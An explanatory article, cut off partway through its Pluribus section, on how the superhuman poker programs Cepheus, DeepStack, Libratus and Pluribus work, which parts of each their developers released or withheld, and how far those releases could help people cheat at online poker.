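# How superhuman poker AI projects decided what to release, and the cheating they feared

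## Poker programs, what can be released, and how they are used to cheat

Between 2015 and 2020, research groups at the University of Alberta, Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built programs that play poker at or above the level of strong professionals. Alberta's Cepheus (2015) nearly solved the smallest version of the game that people play competitively, and its DeepStack (2017) beat professionals at a far larger version. Carnegie Mellon's Libratus beat four specialists at that larger version in January 2017. Pluribus, built by Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, won against tables of professionals in 2019, and Facebook's ReBeL followed in 2020. Poker had attracted researchers for decades because players hold cards their opponents cannot see, much as bidders and negotiators know things the other side does not.

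People play poker online for money against strangers, and a program strong enough for a scientific paper can win money from people who believe they are playing another person. Each group therefore had to decide which parts of its program to publish, if any, since some parts would help a cheat much more than others. Understanding what each part does requires some knowledge of the games and how the programs play them.

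### The games

In Texas hold'em, two players must make forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, before play starts. Each player receives two private cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards in stages: three, one and one. Players bet before the first shared cards appear and again after each stage, so a full hand has four betting rounds. At each turn a player folds (gives up the hand), calls (matches the highest bet) or raises. If everyone else folds, the remaining player takes the pot. Otherwise the best five-card hand wins it.

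Heads-up poker has two players, but no-limit hold'em is usually played at six-player tables. In no-limit, a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips, while limit hold'em fixes the size of bets and the number of raises. This difference in betting rules greatly affects how large a game a computer must handle. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points for heads-up limit, and *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives 10¹⁶¹ for heads-up no-limit.

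Researchers measure a poker player's strength in mbb/game, or thousandths of a big blind won per hand. A professional hopes to win about 50 mbb/game, or 5 big blinds per 100 hands, from a weaker opponent.

Because some cards in poker are hidden, the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. A bluff earns money if the player does it occasionally, but loses money if the opponent has learned to expect it. A good strategy is therefore a set of probabilities, one for every action in every situation, whereas a chess player can look for the best move in a position.

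### Why equilibrium play is safe with two players

All these programs start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Heads-up poker is zero-sum, meaning that one player's winnings are the other's losses (leaving aside the site's fee). Write $u$ for the first player's average winnings. At an equilibrium $(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2^*)$, for any other strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$,

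$$u(\sigma_1, \sigma_2^*) \;\le\; u(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2^*) \;\le\; u(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2).$$

The right-hand inequality provides the guarantee. The second player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply, which in a zero-sum game means that it keeps the first player's winnings as low as possible, so the first player does at least as well against any other strategy. The value in the middle need not be zero in a single hand. Bowling and colleagues showed that the dealer in heads-up limit has an edge of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. But the players take turns as dealer, so the edge cancels and the equilibrium player cannot lose on average.

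An equilibrium strategy only breaks even in rock-paper-scissors, but in poker, as the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group put it, "the best way to not lose money is to win." Poker is complicated enough that human opponents keep making mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy profits from most of those mistakes without looking for them.

No one has computed an exact equilibrium for a poker game of this size, so researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of one. A strategy's exploitability is how much it would lose, relative to the value of the game, to an opponent who knows it completely and responds perfectly. Cepheus reached 0.986 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues had set a threshold of 1 because they reasoned that a perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years could not reliably distinguish an advantage that small from luck.

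The theoretical guarantee that protects a heads-up program does not hold with six players. An opponent who leaves the equilibrium still gains nothing by it, but the money they give up can go to a third player, and a player who kept to the equilibrium may end up worse off. Players may also fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate with the Lemonade Stand Game. Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to achieve it, and if each player works out a different one, they will not end up equally spaced. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding equilibria in games with more than two players, either. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm gave up on finding an equilibrium and aimed to beat elite humans. The evidence that it can do so comes from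 play. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25.

### How a program learns a strategy

The programs find their strategies by playing against themselves, mostly with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). At its core is a rule called regret matching. After each round, the program calculates how much better each action would have done than the action it took, and adds the difference to a running total, the regret for that action. If $R(a)$ is the total for action $a$, the probability of playing $a$ next time is

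$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a),\,0)}{\sum_{b} \max(R(b),\,0)},$$

that is, the action's positive regret divided by the sum of all positive regrets. If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability.

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a game. You play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is a dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. Your regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2. Dividing each by their sum, 3, gives the probabilities for your next play, which are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The table continues for two more rounds, the last from *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020).

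| Round | You play | Opponent plays | Total regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Your next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Round 3 happens to land on the equilibrium, but round 4 will move the strategy off it again whatever the two players do. The strategy in individual rounds keeps jumping about like this indefinitely, but if both players use the rule in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's strategies over all the rounds converges. According to a theorem in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), if neither player's average regret per round exceeds $\epsilon$, then neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by abandoning the average strategy. Regret matching makes the average regret shrink toward zero, so this possible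 gain shrinks toward zero too.

CFR applies the same rule separately at every decision point in poker. A decision point groups all the situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, which the player can't see. CFR weights each regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's play would lead to that point. The program starts by playing at random and repeats the process for as long as its owners are willing to pay for the computing. Cepheus used a faster variant, CFR+, and the Alberta group kept its latest strategy because it turned out better than the average one.

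### Blueprint and search

CFR could cover all of heads-up limit. No-limit is far too large for that, so the programs first shrink it. They include only a few bet sizes in the smaller game, since a bet of $201 is hardly different from one of $200, and they treat similar hands as the same hand. Libratus sorted the 2.4 billion card combinations of the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Running CFR on the smaller game produces a blueprint strategy, which is a rough plan for the whole game, computed in advance.

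During a hand, the program improves on the plan by search. It builds a more detailed model of just the part of the game that the players have reached, and computes a finer strategy for it within seconds. Chess programs also look ahead, but their method fails when information is hidden. For example, a program that looks one move ahead in rock-paper-scissors, and assumes that the opponent plays all three moves equally often, will give every move a score of zero. It may then always play rock, and a real opponent will soon switch to paper.

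Libratus avoided this difficulty by searching mainly late in a hand, when it could compute to the end. Pluribus stops its search earlier and, from that point, lets each player in the calculation choose among four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans toward folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy then does as badly in the calculation as it would in a real game. Before acting on the hand it has, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets do not reveal its cards. DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth at the point where its search stops.

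### The parts that a group can release

A group that has built such a program can publish or hand over each of the following without the others.

| Part | What it contains | What a cheat would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The ideas, the results, some of the settings | A working program, computing power to train it, a connection to a poker site |
| Pseudocode | The steps of the main algorithms in order | The same, with less of the engineering left to guess |
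| Source code | The program itself, ready to train or play | Computing power for training, a connection to a site |
| Trained strategy or network weights | The result of the training | In no-limit, the search software that makes it strong; a connection to a site |
| Match logs | The hands that the program played | A strategy for every situation that did not come up |
| Right to play against it | Practice, and a feel for its style | The program, and any way to ask it about a hand in progress elsewhere |
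| Commercial licence | Permission to use the code on the owner's terms | Everything, unless the cheat is the licensee or buys from one |

Withholding part of a program protects it only if that part is hard to replace, and the computing power needed to do so varied widely. The University of Alberta made its CFR+ code open source, but solving heads-up limit with it took 10.9 terabytes of disk and 68.5 days on 200 machines, or about 900 years of work for a single processor core. Few cheats could have repeated that in 2015. The Pluribus blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or about 1.4 years for a single core, and Brown and Sandholm estimated that renting the computing power would cost $144. The Alberta team was computing a near-perfect solution, while the Pluribus blueprint was only a rough plan. Still, the hardware for a program like Pluribus was easy to get, so only the engineering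 could have kept a cheat from copying it.

Poker programs also came to need less hardware to play. Libratus used 100 processors during its match. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) then described a master-level heads-up no-limit program that ran on an ordinary home computer, with a 4-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. Pluribus later used two processors.

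The trained strategy is more or less the most valuable part of a heads-up limit program, because Cepheus plays directly from its stored solution. In no-limit it is much less valuable. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own earlier program and the strongest of 2016. Using only its trained strategy, called the blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. With its full search, it won by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand. Someone who obtained only the blueprint would have had a program roughly as strong as the previous champion. It would probably still beat most people online, but the version that beat the specialists also used search. Weights like DeepStack's are even less useful alone, because the network only estimates values and a search program is needed to choose bets.

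Match logs reveal only a small part of a program's strategy. Ten thousand hands is a tiny sample of a game with 10¹⁶¹ decision points, and each record shows the action the program drew without the probabilities behind it. Playing against a program also reveals its strategy one action at a time, and because the program's own server deals the cards, a cheat cannot set up the hand he is facing on another site. If a website lets visitors look up the strategy directly, as they could with Cepheus, a cheat playing the game it covers could look up that hand.

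No research group supplies the software that connects its program to a poker site. Someone has to write code that reads the cards and bets off the screen, translates them into the program's terms and clicks the right button in time. They also need accounts, deposits and some way to avoid looking like a machine. A person who types in each situation and clicks the buttons himself can skip nearly all of this.

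### Bots, real-time assistance and who pays

Players use poker programs to cheat in two ways, both of which poker sites forbid. A bot plays on a site by itself through a player's account. With real-time assistance (RTA), a human player consults strategy software during a hand. One poker site's guide, *Third Party Tools and Services* (2015), bans any tool that "plays without human intervention" and separately bans any tool that comments or advises on the current state of the game beyond reporting data and statistics. Red Star Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* covers bots and RTA in a single rule.

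The software used for real-time assistance (RTA) often has legitimate uses. A solver computes near-equilibrium play for a situation that the user enters, and players buy solvers mainly to study between sessions. Using one during a hand is cheating. To establish cheating, a site therefore has to know when a player used the solver, not just that it is on their computer.

A cheat who uses a poker program takes money from the other players at the table. The site collects its fee whoever wins, so it loses money later, if customers leave. How much the other players lose depends on how well they play, and results against the program Cepheus give some idea of the range. Bowling and colleagues took 821 people who had each played at least 500 games against it online and sorted them into five tiers by results. The bottom tier lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/game), and the top tier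 lost 87. With a big blind of $2, that is $45 and about $17 per hundred hands. These people weren't playing for money and may have been careless, so the gap might be narrower with real stakes. A cheat with several accounts at a six-player table has a further advantage, because he can see the private cards of all his accounts.

The British Gambling Commission's standard for online games between customers, *RTS 16*, aims to make customers aware that they may be gambling against software. They would have trouble finding out for themselves. The Alberta group calculated that in limit hold'em, going by money alone, it takes around 50,000 hands to be 95% confident that a win rate of 5 big blinds per hundred hands is more than luck. The professionals who faced Pluribus played about 180 hands an hour across four tables at once, according to the supplement to Brown and Sandholm (2019), *Superhuman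 AI for multiplayer poker*. At that pace, a player losing 5 big blinds per hundred hands to a bot would need some 280 hours against it to be that confident the losses were more than bad luck, and even then couldn't tell from the losses alone whether the opponent was a bot or a better human.

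## What the University of Alberta released, from Poki to DeepStack

The University of Alberta began research on poker programs in 1992 and produced its first player, Loki, in 1997, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a computer program took the gambling out of poker*. For years the group mainly let people play against its programs, but in 2015 it published the code that had solved an entire game. With DeepStack, in 2017, it described the method in detail but released code only for a toy version of poker.

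### Programs to play against

Poki, one of the early programs, played visitors for free through the Computer Poker Research Group's website. The group later took that service down and sent people to Poker Academy, a commercial version of its training software. Buyers got Poki and a second program, Sparbot, as practice opponents, but not the programs' source code.

Poker Academy also let users connect their own bots for testing. This mattered in 2006, when the group entered the first Annual Computer Poker Competition with a program already on sale in a version called Sparbot. Rivals could practise against it day and night. Michael Bowling, who led the group, "thought that would be a huge disadvantage," he said in the Computer Poker Research Group's announcement, *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*. He was worried about losing the competition, and the announcement doesn't mention cheating.

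Alberta won every match anyway, but the runner-up came fairly close. Teppo Salonen, a hobbyist in California, had become interested in poker bots through Poker Academy. He developed his program, Bluffbot, over about a year, using a practice opponent and ideas that the Alberta group had published in 2002. Bluffbot lost to Alberta's entry by 50 mbb/game in the faster of two tournaments and by 110 in the slower one. The Alberta group had entered older, well-tested programs rather than its strongest.

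The group's next well-known program, Polaris, played two public matches against professionals. It lost narrowly to Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in 2007. Two years earlier, according to Card Player, Laak had narrowly beaten another Alberta program, Poki-X, at an event hosted by an online poker room. Polaris narrowly won its second match, in 2008. It finished 195 big blinds ahead over 6,000 hands, or about 33 mbb/game, according to Card Player's *How Supercomputers Will Transform The Way We Learn Poker*.

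Before the first match, the Computer Poker Research Group promised in *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* to publish the match logs and to let Poker Academy Online customers play a version of Polaris as soon as possible. After the second match, those customers could practise against the exact version that had just beaten professionals, but only in Poker Academy's own online rooms.

This access ended for practical reasons. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group explained that Poker Academy no longer existed and that Poki had become too old to run with the group's newer research software. The group suggested that people writing poker programs enter the annual competition, where their programs could still play against Alberta's.

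The researchers knew about bots in online poker. Bowling told the American radio programme Marketplace (2011) that he doubted the bots on sale could win, because someone who owned a winning program would use it rather than sell it. By then the biggest poker sites had hired colleagues of his to catch bots.

### Open code for a toy game

The group also gave away source code for Leduc hold'em, a small game that researchers use for experiments. The deck has six cards. Each player receives one, the dealer turns up one more, and there are two rounds of betting. A player whose card matches the shared card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. With a limit of two bets per round, the game has 288 decision points.

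The Computer Poker Research Group's *Open CFR implemented in the LEDUC card game* offers a program written by Kevin Waugh, a member of the group, under a BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The download includes instructions for training strategies and playing them. A strategy for Leduc hold'em wins nothing on a poker site, but the code gives programmers a working example of CFR. Applying it to a game people play for money would take much more engineering and computing.

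### What it means that Cepheus "essentially weakly solved" a game

In January 2015 the group announced that heads-up limit hold'em was "essentially weakly solved." The word "weakly" comes from the computer scientist Victor Allis, who graded solved games in three levels:

- In an ultra-weakly solved game, researchers know what perfect play achieves from the opening position, though perhaps not how to play that way.
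- In a weakly solved game, they have a strategy that achieves this result from the opening position, with a reasonable amount of computing.
- In a strongly solved game, they have one that does so from every legal position.

Bowling and colleagues point out that the strongest grade has no clear meaning in poker, because the value of a position partway through a hand depends on how the players would have reached it with other cards.

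"Essentially" refers to the threshold of 1 mbb/game, below which a lifetime of play could not reveal the error. The threshold comes from a short calculation:

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per game.}$$

The number under the root is the 61 million hands of that lifetime. The 5 is the standard deviation of a single hand, in big blinds, and a player's result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value about one time in twenty. A strategy that loses less than 0.00105 big blinds per game to a perfect opponent therefore has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing ahead after all those hands. Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, or 0.000986 big blinds, is just below that threshold.

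Cepheus plays the same way against everyone, so it does not win as much as possible. Neil Burch, one of its creators, told Koebler that a professional might win more from a bad player like Burch than Cepheus would, because the professional would exploit his particular mistakes (*This Robot Is the Best Limit Texas Hold'Em Player in the World*).

### The computation behind Cepheus

The group faced two obstacles, memory and time. Even after the researchers merged situations that differ only by suit, the game had 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, and storing a strategy and regrets for all of them would have taken 262 terabytes. They reduced this to 10.9 terabytes by rounding and compressing the numbers. They then split the game into 110,565 parts across 199 machines, and one more machine handled the start of the game. Each machine loaded a part from its disk, updated it and saved it again. One pass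 through the game took about an hour, and the computation ran for 1,579 passes.

To save time, they used CFR+, an algorithm by Oskari Tammelin, a programmer outside the university. In ordinary CFR, an action that has done badly builds up a large negative regret, and it may have to do well for many rounds before the program tries it again. CFR+ resets any negative regret to zero, so the program returns to the action as soon as it proves useful. The group found that CFR+ needed considerably less computing than the best earlier versions of CFR.

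### Free code and an expensive strategy

Bowling and colleagues attached the source code to their paper in *Science*. The Computer Poker Research Group also offers it for download under a BSD licence, and describes it as the implementation that solved the game and created Cepheus. In a second 2015 paper, *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues examined how much the parts of the algorithm and the engineering choices contributed to its success, which left little of the method secret.

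Anyone who downloaded the code still had to compute the strategy, which had taken the group 900 core-years on clusters from two Canadian public computing organisations, Compute Canada and Calcul Québec. A repeat could have taken somewhat less computing, because the group had also computed an average strategy that it then threw away. As a rough guide to price, the later cost estimate for Pluribus works out at 1.2 cents per core-hour. At that rate the whole computation would cost about $92,000, though renting the machines in 2015 would probably have cost more.

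That is a high price for a cheat, but it is the price of near-perfection, and a cheat can win with much less. Bowling and colleagues later played Cepheus against the group's older programs, with the following results in mbb/game:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (2003), the core of Alberta's 2006 entry | Not calculated | 74.9 ± 23.7 | A version of the 2006 entry, sold as Sparbot |
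| Polaris (2007) | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 | A version promised to Poker Academy Online customers |
| Polaris (2008) | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 | Play on Poker Academy Online |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 | Free play, free look-up of the strategy, source code |

Cepheus won only 22 mbb/game from the 2008 Polaris, even though Polaris was far more exploitable, because Cepheus isn't designed to exploit opponents' weaknesses. It won 87 mbb/game from the best fifth of the regular human visitors to its website. A program like Polaris would therefore probably have earned a cheat nearly as much as Cepheus against ordinary opponents.

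Programs of that kind also took much less computation. In 2012 E. Jackson reported on Slumbot, which ran CFR on commodity hardware. He had solved a simplified version of heads-up limit hold'em with roughly one 360th as many decision points as the full game, the largest that anyone had solved before Cepheus. So when the Alberta group released its code, a capable programmer could already build a strong limit player with less computation, and the code added less to what a cheat could do than one might assume from the word "solved".

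### The public website

On the day of the announcement, the University of Alberta invited readers of *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) to play against Cepheus online or query its strategy, so others did not have to compute the strategy again. Dustin Morrill, a student in the group, built the interface for these matches. He writes on his own page that he had also helped make an open-source web interface for playing against poker bots.

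Over about two years, Bowling and colleagues counted 39,564 usernames and 3,564,094 games on the site, but only 7,878 of those users finished a match of 100 games. Cepheus won 169.9 mbb/game overall, though the researchers warned that this was a poor guide to its results against strong players because so many visitors were casual.

The look-up function was of limited use for learning. New Scientist's *Software can now beat any human player at poker* (2015) observed that Bowling's strategy fills too many terabytes for anyone to read through. Tim Reiff, a former professional who wrote his own poker program, told Card Player that the site might recommend betting a certain hand 6.4 percent of the time, and that nobody could memorise all these percentages or easily see the reasons for them.

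None of this would have stopped a cheat from looking up a single hand, because the roughly $92,000 of computing protected only the full strategy. A cheat who wanted a bot would still have needed a way to get many answers quickly, but a human player could have looked up hands in a second window as he played.

### What the researchers said about online poker

Someone in the group had evidently thought about this kind of cheating. *Poker's Deus Ex Machina (Part II)* (2015), a post on a blog about poker and the law, quotes a statement that it attributes to Cepheus's researchers, without naming the writer. The writer concedes that online poker had "no effective checks against referencing Cepheus while play is ongoing," but predicts little harm because there was "effectively no environment left to traumatize."

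The explanation was the rake, the fee that a poker site takes out of the pot. Two equally skilled players both lose money over time, because neither wins enough from the other to cover the fee. As players came to understand heads-up limit hold'em better, the differences in skill shrank, and more of them could beat their opponents, but not by enough to cover the rake. The decline of online poker also pushed players to lower stakes, where the fee takes a larger share of the winnings. Players responded by refusing to play anyone who looked about as good as they were.

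The writer had checked PokerStars, the largest site, on a Saturday evening. At stakes above a dollar, players were waiting for an opponent at thirty-five heads-up limit tables, and a game was under way at one other.

The count is decent evidence that few people were playing the game for money at the time, but it is a single count from one site. It also can't show whether cheats went on to use Cepheus, because the blog posted the statement on January 20, less than two weeks after the announcement. The argument also depends on the game being nearly dead already. According to the statement, Cepheus would "undoubtedly" have damaged a competitive online game, so it gives no reason to think that releasing a similar program for a popular game would be safe.

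The other reassurance at the time was that Cepheus could not play the games most people played. Koebler wrote that online poker was not dead, because no-limit was far more popular and nowhere near solved. Burch told him that solving no-limit directly seemed unlikely to be feasible even in the distant future, and Bowling said in Inside Science's *Programmers Take On Texas Hold 'em, And Win* (2015) that it would probably never happen. In the same article, Avi Rubin, a security researcher and poker player at Johns Hopkins University, called Cepheus "no threat to human poker players" because the games they played were far more complicated.

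They were right about solving no-limit, but a program can win people's money without solving the game. Burch had told Koebler that a program with specific poker knowledge added could play no-limit "very very well" and lose only the guarantee of perfection. Less than two years later his own group had such a program, although it relied more on a neural network than on poker knowledge.

These remarks all concern the likely effect of Cepheus, and none explains why the group released the code. In the *Science* paper, Bowling and colleagues justify the research by its possible uses in security and medicine, and by "the sheer fun of the thing," a phrase from a remark attributed to Alan Turing. They do not discuss gambling as a reason to publish or hold back.

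### How DeepStack works

A joint team from Alberta and two universities in Prague developed DeepStack. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that, unlike Cepheus, stores no complete strategy. The program computes a new strategy each time it has to act, then discards it.

To do this, DeepStack keeps two lists throughout the hand. The first is its own range, the probability that it would hold each possible pair of private cards given how it has played so far. The second gives a value for each pair the opponent might hold, which measures how much the opponent could expect to win with those cards from this point on. On its turn, DeepStack goes through the following steps.

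1. It builds a small model of the game from the current position. The model allows folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet, and betting everything. Early in a hand it extends only to the end of the betting round, and after the fourth shared card it extends to the end of the hand.
2. It runs CFR on this model, usually for 1,000 rounds. In the calculation, the opponent may take the stored value for his cards instead of playing on. This stops DeepStack from choosing a strategy that looks good on average but concedes too much to certain hands.
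3. Where the model stops before the end of the hand, a neural network estimates the rest. It receives the size of the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand that either player could hold. The ranges change as CFR adjusts the strategies, so DeepStack consults the network again in each round of the calculation.
4. It picks an action at random, using the probabilities that CFR has found for the cards it actually holds.
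5. It updates both lists and discards the strategy. If it would have bet four times as often with a pair of aces as with a pair of twos, then after a bet it counts aces four times as heavily relative to twos. It replaces the opponent's values with those it has just computed for the chosen action.

When an opponent bets, DeepStack builds its next model from the actual pot and doesn't need to update either list. Programs that follow a stored blueprint have to treat an unusual bet as if it were one of the sizes in their plan, and opponents can exploit the difference.

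The networks learned from random poker situations, not from human games. The team generated 10 million situations with four shared cards and solved each one, allowing only a few bet sizes. It trained one network on the solutions, used that network to help solve a million situations with three shared cards, and then trained a second network on those solutions.

Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on how far such a program can fall short of perfect play. If the network's errors are smaller than $\epsilon$ and each calculation runs for $T$ rounds of CFR, then

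$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\,\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend only on the game. A better network and longer calculations therefore bring the play as close to an equilibrium as desired. The guarantee does not cover the version that played people, since that version considered only a few bet sizes in order to act at human speed.

### DeepStack against professionals

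The International Federation of Poker helped the team recruit 33 players from 17 countries, all of whom described themselves as professionals. The team asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks in late 2016 and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three. Eleven finished, one of them after the deadline. The others played between 7 and 1,901 hands.

Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 mbb/game. Because luck has a large effect on such results, the researchers also used estimates of each hand's value to remove much of the luck of the cards and of DeepStack's own random choices. The adjusted figure was 486 ± 40. Against the eleven players who finished, it was 394, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the eleven lost 70 ± 119, which is within the margin of error. Phil Laak, who had narrowly beaten Poki-X in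 2005, lost 212 ± 143.

The size of the win reflects the weakness of the opposition as much as the strength of the program. According to *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, two of the eleven players who finished lost about 1,000 mbb/game, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Specialists in heads-up no-limit with more money at stake would presumably have done better. The result was still alarming for online poker, where most players are not specialists either.

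DeepStack also needed only a single consumer graphics card to make its decisions in under five seconds on average hands. Amii, the Alberta institute where several of the researchers worked, compares this equipment to a simple gaming laptop in *DeepStack* (2017). A cheat with a copy of the finished program and its networks could therefore have run it at home.

### What the DeepStack team released

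The team published almost everything except that copy. The paper and its supplement give pseudocode for the whole algorithm, the network structure, the method for generating the training data, and the bet sizes and number of CFR rounds for each stage of a hand. They also include records of every hand the professionals played.

The team's released code plays no-limit Leduc hold'em, the six-card game with bets of any size. It is a complete working example. One part solves random situations and trains a network, and another uses the network to play. It comes with a tutorial and the software that deals the cards. To make it play full hold'em, a programmer would have to add the real deck and the extra betting rounds, find a way to group similar hands, and solve millions of much larger situations to train new networks. Outsiders later extended it to full hold'em.

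The team did not release the code or the trained networks for hold'em itself. Moravčík and colleagues do not discuss releasing code in the main text of their paper, and the team is not known to have explained why it stopped at Leduc. Concern about cheating would have been a sensible reason, but the decision alone is not evidence that the researchers had that concern.

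## Libratus and Pluribus: published methods, withheld code and exclusive licences

A few weeks after DeepStack's matches ended, four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em played Libratus at a Pittsburgh casino. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had built it with his doctoral student Noam Brown. Two years later the pair produced Pluribus, which plays at tables of six. They published the methods behind both programs in *Science* but withheld the code. In the Pluribus paper, they said that releasing the code was too risky because people play poker for money. The DeepStack team is not known to have given a reason. Sandholm and Brown also disclosed in the paper that two companies they part-owned held exclusive rights to most of the Pluribus code.

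### How Libratus works

In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe a program with three modules. One of them computes the blueprint before the match, using a reduced game with about 10¹² decision points instead of 10¹⁶¹. They chose which bet sizes to keep mostly by looking at what strong programs had bet in earlier computer competitions. They kept every hand separate in the first two betting rounds, but sorted the 55 million possible hands of the third round into 2.5 million groups. The module then runs a version of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole game each time, and that spends less time on lines of play that have done very badly.

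The search module takes over from the third betting round. It computes a finer strategy for the rest of the hand, treating every hand separately and considering many more bet sizes. The rest of a poker hand can't safely be treated as a separate problem, because if Libratus began to play some position more cautiously than the blueprint does, opponents might gain by steering certain hands toward that position. The module therefore starts from the blueprint's estimates of what each position is worth and looks only for strategies at least as safe as the blueprint. If the opponent has already made a mistake in the hand, Libratus can give back some of the money it gained, which leaves it more strategies to choose from. Like DeepStack, the module computes a new strategy for the exact amount of each bet the opponent makes.

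In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still rounded unusual bets to a nearby size in its blueprint, and the professionals could try to exploit the error. The self-improvement module reduced that error as the match went on. It identified bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint, computed strategies for a few of them, and added these to the blueprint.

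The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, with the four players competing for a $200,000 prize pool. Libratus won 147 mbb/game and beat each player individually. At blinds of $50 and $100, its lead was about $1.8 million in chips. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, gave a p-value of 0.0002, meaning a program no better than its opponents would do at least this well about once in 5,000 matches.

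Few cheats could have run Libratus. The project used about 25 million core-hours, roughly half of them on experiments and evaluation. Computing the blueprint took about 6 million core-hours, which would cost about $70,000 at the rate of 1.2 cents per core-hour later used to estimate the cost of Pluribus. During the match, the search for each game ran on 50 nodes of a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center.

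### Pseudocode, a demonstration and a licence

In December 2017, just after *Science* published the Libratus paper, Sandholm and Brown answered questions on Reddit. One person wanted to write their own code for a different application. Sandholm and Brown replied that the paper contained pseudocode and that the core idea was easy to understand. But their program also relied on many poker-specific details that made it run "orders of magnitude faster," and these took a while to understand and implement correctly. Anyone copying Libratus to play poker would need those details, though Sandholm and Brown thought that people working on other problems could probably ignore them.

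Another person asked whether such programs would end online poker. Sandholm and Brown answered that sites could make bots unprofitable by catching enough of them. They did not mention keeping the code private as a safeguard.

Libratus's developers let audience members play against it at full strength on 13 August 2019, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Macao, according to IJCAI's *Libratus live demonstration*. The program stayed on the supercomputer in Pittsburgh.

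By then the technology was also a commercial asset. Sandholm's 2017 conference paper on Libratus had listed Strategic Machine, a company he founded, among his affiliations. That December, Spice (2017) reported for the university in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* that Strategic Machine held an exclusive licence to the technology. In November 2018, *CSD's Sandholm, Brown To Receive Minsky Medal* (Spice, 2018) said that another of Sandholm's companies, Strategy Robot, was also an exclusive licensee. Two companies can both hold exclusive licences if each has its own field of use.

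A code owner who grants an exclusive licence normally promises not to let anyone else use the code in the agreed field. Publishing the code for anyone to use would ordinarily break that promise unless the licensee consented.

### How Pluribus computes its blueprint

In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Sandholm said he had not believed that a program could do as well against several opponents. The game grows exponentially with the number of players. Facebook (2019), where Brown was by then a researcher, estimated that the earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

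Pluribus learns its blueprint through counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), with six copies of itself playing one another. In each training iteration, it deals a hand and updates the regrets of only one copy.

The earliest regrets come from random play, so they are nearly worthless. In ordinary CFR the first round still has a weight of $1/T$ in the total after $T$ rounds. During the early part of training, Pluribus instead gives round 1 a weight of 1, round 2 a weight of 2, and so on, which reduces the share of the first round to

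$$\frac{1}{1+2+\dots+T} = \frac{2}{T(T+1)}.$$

After 100 rounds, that is one part in 5,050 instead of one part in 100. Brown and Sandholm suspect that this made training about three times as fast. They also had the program ignore most actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of rounds. They think their changes to this technique roughly doubled the speed again. To save memory, the program set aside space for a sequence of bets only when it first came up, and 251 million of the 665 million possible sequences never came up.

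Pluribus's blueprint takes little computing to produce, but it is coarse. After the first betting round, it sorts all possible hands into 200 groups per round, whereas Libratus had more than a million. Pluribus therefore plays directly from its blueprint only in the first betting round and searches in all the others.

### Depth-limited search

Searching to the end of a hand takes too long when several players are still in it. If more than two players see the first three shared cards, Pluribus looks ahead only to the next shared card, or to the second raise if that comes sooner. It must then estimate the value of the position at that point. Brown and Sandholm thought that training neural networks to do this, as the DeepStack team had done, might not be feasible with six players.

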